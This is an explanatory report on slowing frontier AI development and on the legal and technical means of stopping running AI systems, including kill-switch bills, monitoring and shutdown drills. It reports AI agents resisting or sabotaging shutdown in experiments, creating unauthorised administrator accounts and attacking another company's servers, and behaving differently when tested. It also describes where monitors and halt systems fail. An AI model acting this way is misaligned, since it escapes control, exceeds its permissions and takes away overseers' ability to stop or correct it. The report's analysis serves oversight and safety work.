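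Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the main training of its next one by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

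Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would probably be shorter because researchers could still use the previous model while they waited. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months.

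Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of Anthropic's announcement, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November.

If every developer faced a prisoner's dilemma, none should have paused alone. OpenAI and Anthropic did, which suggests that a short pause can be in the interest of a company that fears an accident, strict regulation or the loss of worried employees. But these pauses lasted weeks, and neither company stopped competing, so the pauses are weak evidence that a company would accept one long enough to lose its place in the market.

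### What outsiders can check

In June, the analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that tracking computers and research scattered around the world is far harder than monitoring nuclear facilities. An outsider can look at three things to judge whether a developer has slowed down, each with a different weakness.

| What to check | Who can see it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip makers, cloud companies and power suppliers can see much of it from outside | Better methods get more out of the same compute |
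| A model's abilities | Anyone with access to the model | The developer may not share its newest model, and a model may behave differently when tested |
| Day-to-day practice | Embedded evaluators | The company decides what they can enter and read |

Compute is the easiest of these to count, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued on 4 December that it is a poor guide to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California's AI safety law uses that figure to define a frontier model, so a pacing rule based only on that threshold could miss models it was meant to slow.

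*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives an earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency increases about sixfold a year. At that rate, a fixed cap on compute would weaken quickly. After two years, a developer that stayed under the cap could train a model that would take about 36 times as much compute with today's methods.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei would rather block the training or release of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, although his essay gives no values for the thresholds. Such a rule would follow the danger more closely than a limit on compute. It would also suit Anthropic if the company is good at getting more from less compute. Yet Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Counting chips still helps reveal who might be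 running a large project in secret, which capability tests cannot do if inspectors don't know that a model exists. However, it works less well for smaller runs, as the limits of chip controls show.

An evaluator inside the company could check whether researchers had left a new model unused for 14 days, which nobody could learn from chip sales or public tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company gave six METR staff access like an employee's in October. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to The Straits Times, METR soon reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with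 AI's help. A competitor could hardly have measured that speedup from outside.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangements but wrote that evaluators had not received the same full access as an employee, because both companies want to protect their intellectual property. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that the audits would remain voluntary and under company control until the companies settled and published their commitments. Payments from the companies may also compromise the audits. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator hired by a company may be reluctant to lose the contract, whereas Ostrom's monitors answered to everyone who shared the resource.

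### Who would gain from a slower race?

Some critics suspect that pacing would protect the companies already in front. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said a refusal would show that the plan was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition is making AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it proposed to slow down.

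This fits the earlier point that a leader loses less from a universal pause than a follower does. A policy can protect both the public and the market leader, so this doesn't show that the danger is invented. Anthropic later delayed its own model without waiting for a law, which partly answers Sacks but not Gomez, whose complaint is about who writes the rules.

Trump called the idea that AI might take over the world a "HOAX", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. At the signing of the accord, he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that there would probably be no second place. A government that sees the contest this way believes a single round of racing can decide everything, so the prospect of later rounds gives it little reason to hold back.

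Chinese state media had a different objection. China Daily compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from governing the technology. They have some grounds for this, because Amodei's essay calls for China to cooperate on safety while also calling for advanced chips to be kept from China. A government is unlikely to trust a pause if its rivals plan to use the time to extend their lead.

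### If a leading developer leaves

A coalition can survive a defection if the remaining members still prefer pausing to racing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that the outcome can depend on one member's tolerance. Suppose one of six developers starts racing, and the other five will tolerate at most 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 racing rivals. The least tolerant starts racing too, which makes two racers and leads the next to join them, and so on until all six are racing. If the developer that would tolerate one racer would instead tolerate two, the collapse would stop there, with four developers still pausing.

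How long the other companies can keep pausing after one breaks the agreement depends largely on how far behind that company is. They can pause for months before a company that is a year behind catches up, but they have much less time if a leading company defects. Amodei said that only a few months usually separate the American developers from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If each waiting period of 60 to 90 days delayed the Americans by its full length and China didn't slow down, a lead of six to 12 months would be gone after two to six waiting periods.

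AI developers had no joint limit to defect from in the autumn of 2026. Google's releases did not end Anthropic's delay, which Anthropic had tied to its own progress on safety, not to what its rivals did. A rival cannot easily break a pause like this, but a company is unlikely to offer a long one. Amodei accepts that voluntary restraint is not enough, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He wants the law to bind every frontier developer in the United States. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the regulator would then become the single point of failure. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to race, so it could keep the American companies slowing down together only while they stayed ahead.

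## Who can order a distributed AI system to stop, and how would the order be carried out?

A law that limits how fast developers build new models would not settle who may stop a system that is already running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and other AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None of the 40 fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again.

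Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that talk of a "kill switch" makes a legal problem look like an engineering one. The technical power to stop a system, the authority to order a stop and the duty to act often belong to different parties. A company may be able to stop a system because it controls the machines, accounts or connections, while a government may have the authority to order a stop but no such control. Either may also have a duty to act when certain evidence appears.

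Sometimes people have the power and the authority to stop something and still do nothing. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. He died ten days later. In June, OpenAI's staff likewise had the power to stop their test when they found agents using an internal service as a message board, but advised against it.

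Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 reported cases of harm involving AI. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop was possible in principle, those involving fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly lacked someone with clear authority to order it, while those involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. These figures are rough because they depend on which incidents people reported and how the models classified them.

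### Why one order may not be enough

Suppose a Spanish company runs an agent on a rented server in Germany. The agent uses a model hosted by an American company and has a downloaded model as a backup. The American government could order that company to cut the agent off, but the agent would switch to its backup. A German court could order the hosting company to shut down the server, but a copy of the agent elsewhere could carry on. The Spanish company could stop everything if it were willing and still had all the passwords. If it refused, the authorities would need several orders in different countries to take effect at about the same time.

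A government's power to stop an AI system depends heavily on where the weights are. In June 2026, a US government order that concerned only foreign users of two Anthropic models led Anthropic to switch both models off worldwide. The same government has no direct power over a model that someone in another country has downloaded, and would have to ask that country's authorities to act under their own laws.

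Telling the agents to stop is unreliable. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial, and in a more realistic set of tests, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time.

An AI model can act only by producing requests, such as a command to send an email, which an ordinary program carries out. Whoever controls that program or its accounts can stop the agent without the model's cooperation, so a stop order should go to them.

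### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a federal power of this kind in the *AI Kill Switch Act*. The table summarises the bill's main terms.

| Question | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | Those developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices |
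| Which companies? | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others as a hosted service or in a similar way, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down |
| Who may give an emergency order? | The secretary of homeland security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
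| What are the penalties? | Up to $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The secretary could give an order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system, or somebody else, sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
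- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these has no minimum level of harm, so, read literally, it could include an agent that cheats on a programming task. The bill's main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate, so the secretary might only order a company to slow a model down or disable one of its abilities.

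The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would not get its own switch or access to the company's servers. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this through audits or inspections.

The bill fits the July attack on Hugging Face poorly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers systems that companies offer to others, but the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, which may explain the mismatch. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached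 another company's servers, but the bill's text is unclear on this. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is longer than the five days in which the July attack took place.

The cost threshold leaves out decentralised training runs such as Covenant-72B. Its 160 chips would have cost about $1,000 an hour to rent, and at that rate it would take more than 11 years to spend $100 million. The secretary could revise the definitions every year, but would still need a company to regulate.

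### The Senate bill and its prospects

Republican senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a shutdown mechanism in any advanced model sold in the United States. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to speed the bill through under a procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that the requirement was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

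Neither bill had become law by early December. The House bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted a vote before the current Congress ends. Bills not passed by then must start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in kill switches in both parties but calls the timing uncertain, because Democrats will control Congress under a Republican president. Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

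### Three cases

Under Article 26(5) of the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must suspend it if they have reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty will not apply before December 2027. Perez objects that the Act leaves unclear who may order a suspension and when use may resume.

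California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy they controlled. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train such a model.

| Measure | A company's own agents | A downloaded model run abroad | An agent with no identifiable owner |
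|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered if the company is large enough, but not during tests | Out of reach | Reachable only through a covered company whose model it uses |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company decides | Out of reach of the company's switch | Reachable only if the model's provider acts |
| EU Article 26(5) | Covered only for high-risk uses | Covered if an organisation in the EU puts it to a high-risk use | Nobody to carry out the duty |
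| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered, including during training | Out of reach | Reachable only if it rented a very large amount of computing |

SB 1047 would have suited the July incident best, because its shutdown requirement applied whether or not a model had been released. It would have required OpenAI to be able to stop its agents. But it did not give any official emergency power to order a shutdown, so OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop them.

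The European approach has an advantage for downloaded models. If a French hospital uses a Chinese open-weight model for a high-risk purpose, the duty falls on the hospital, which can switch off its copy when the developer cannot. A criminal would ignore the duty. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says that the House bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models. The bill might still apply to a big American company that hosted such a model for customers, since the text does not require the host to have developed it.

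No measure in the table works well against an agent without a known owner. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) calls this an "accountability gap" and distinguishes it from an "incapacitation gap", in which the authorities know who is responsible but that person cannot change the system. The paper's example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. In either case, the authorities have to turn to others who can withdraw something the system needs, such as a host or a model provider.

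### Identities, expiry dates and drills

Those companies must be able to tell which agent an order concerns. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* advise companies to list all their agents and give each its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it. An administrator can then revoke the agent's access to a service without locking out its owner. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that agents use.

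Revocation depends on every service learning that a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire by themselves avoid this problem. Suppose 1,200 agents have credentials that last an hour, with expiry times spread evenly. If the company stops renewing them, about 600 agents lose access within 30 minutes and the rest by the end of the hour. This works even if an order to stop gets lost, as does an agreement to stop at a set time unless a renewal arrives. But agents that can issue themselves new credentials could keep their access, and OpenAI's agents had created 22 administrator accounts.

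A register of running agents has a similar weakness, because it lists only those that somebody has registered. A company can compare its register with its computing bills and network traffic to find the rest. A public register would be harder to check. For example, Moltbook's 1.5 million registrations were a poor guide to how many agents were running.

A company can test its controls with a drill, in which it starts a team of agents, orders a halt and looks for anything still active. Checking only a sample could be misleading, because if 34 of 1,200 agents kept running, a random check of 100 would miss all of them about one time in 20. Inspectors would also have to look for copies on other companies' machines and, as Perez notes, for tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent. They should then wait to see whether any work resumes. In July, OpenAI found one last version of its research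 model running four days after the company thought it had stopped them all.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has since built a faster system. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central control can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, before such an order, an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

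Most of the delay may therefore come from deciding whether to order a shutdown. On the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face, the recovered logs show about 320 actions an hour. At that rate, agents would take about 160 actions in 30 minutes but only about three in 35 seconds. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, which would save time but leave nobody to catch a false alarm.

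A halt system can't help if the monitoring misses the problem. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the July breach. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and reported the results with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight of them every time.

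The system works only on computers that OpenAI controls, so it cannot stop other people's copies of the company's open-weight models. Stopping the output also does not undo what an agent has already done, such as leaving a program running on somebody else's server.

### Building limits into shared protocols

Hu and Rong argue that when nobody can receive an order, or the person who receives it cannot carry it out, governance has to move into protocols, the shared technical rules that programs follow to exchange messages or money. They draw on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate an existing activity and rules that define one. Drivers can break a speed limit, but a chess move that breaks the rules doesn't count as a move. A payment protocol could similarly refuse any transfer from an agent whose credential had expired, without anyone having to find the agent's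 owner.

Somebody still has to write such rules, and that person or group may be easier to identify than the owners of thousands of agents. Writing the rules also gives the protocol's designers a great deal of power, so Hu and Rong set four ethical conditions: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. For a protocol that can cut off agents, legitimacy would plausibly require that the people affected have a say in authorising the rules. Contestability would mean that the owner of a wrongly blocked agent could appeal. Transparency would mean that outsiders could see the rules and how operators apply them, and non-domination would mean that no one group could use the rules to control others at will.

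The Sui blockchain's response to the Cetus theft met these conditions only in part, because a vote was held before the money was returned but not before it was frozen. A protocol also binds only those who use it, and the thief had already moved some of the money to other blockchains. Agents on hijacked devices could likewise exchange messages through their own network. Built-in limits should work best on agents that need something the protocol controls, such as payments from ordinary customers.

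### Mistaken orders, broken services and attackers

It can be hard to judge whether an order to stop is justified. Outsiders cannot tell whether the June order against Anthropic was a mistake, because the government never published its evidence. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Full access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method.

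The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Because the order would stay in force throughout, a company could be shut down for days before a judge looked at the evidence, though suspending every disputed order would be dangerous in a real emergency. An official could abuse the power to issue these orders to punish a company, and Congress would receive the required report only after the order.

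Stopping an AI system can do damage even when the stop is justified. Operators shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order, because suddenly cutting the power could make a reaction overheat or release toxic gas. Services that depend on AI may need similar care. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's water. Halting the agent would not restore the water right away, because the plants would need days to restart. Under the House bill, the secretary would consider such disruption when writing the rules. The secretary would also consider having companies move services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, though a backup on the same servers might fail too.

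A shutdown system would also attract attackers. Marlin, a commentator quoted by Computer Weekly, says a shutdown button at every major AI company would be a prize for anyone who wants to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. Attackers have already targeted the shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, where investigators in 2017 found malware built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely. Simpler tricks can fool AI agents. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

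Requiring several people to approve a shutdown order would make the order harder to forge. Suppose three officials each hold a digital key and any two can authorise an order. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others, the chance of stealing at least two is about 0.03%. If each official is unreachable 10% of the time, a genuine order fails about 3% of the time, compared with 10% for a single key holder. Requiring all three signatures would make forgery rarer still, but a genuine order would then fail 27% of the time.
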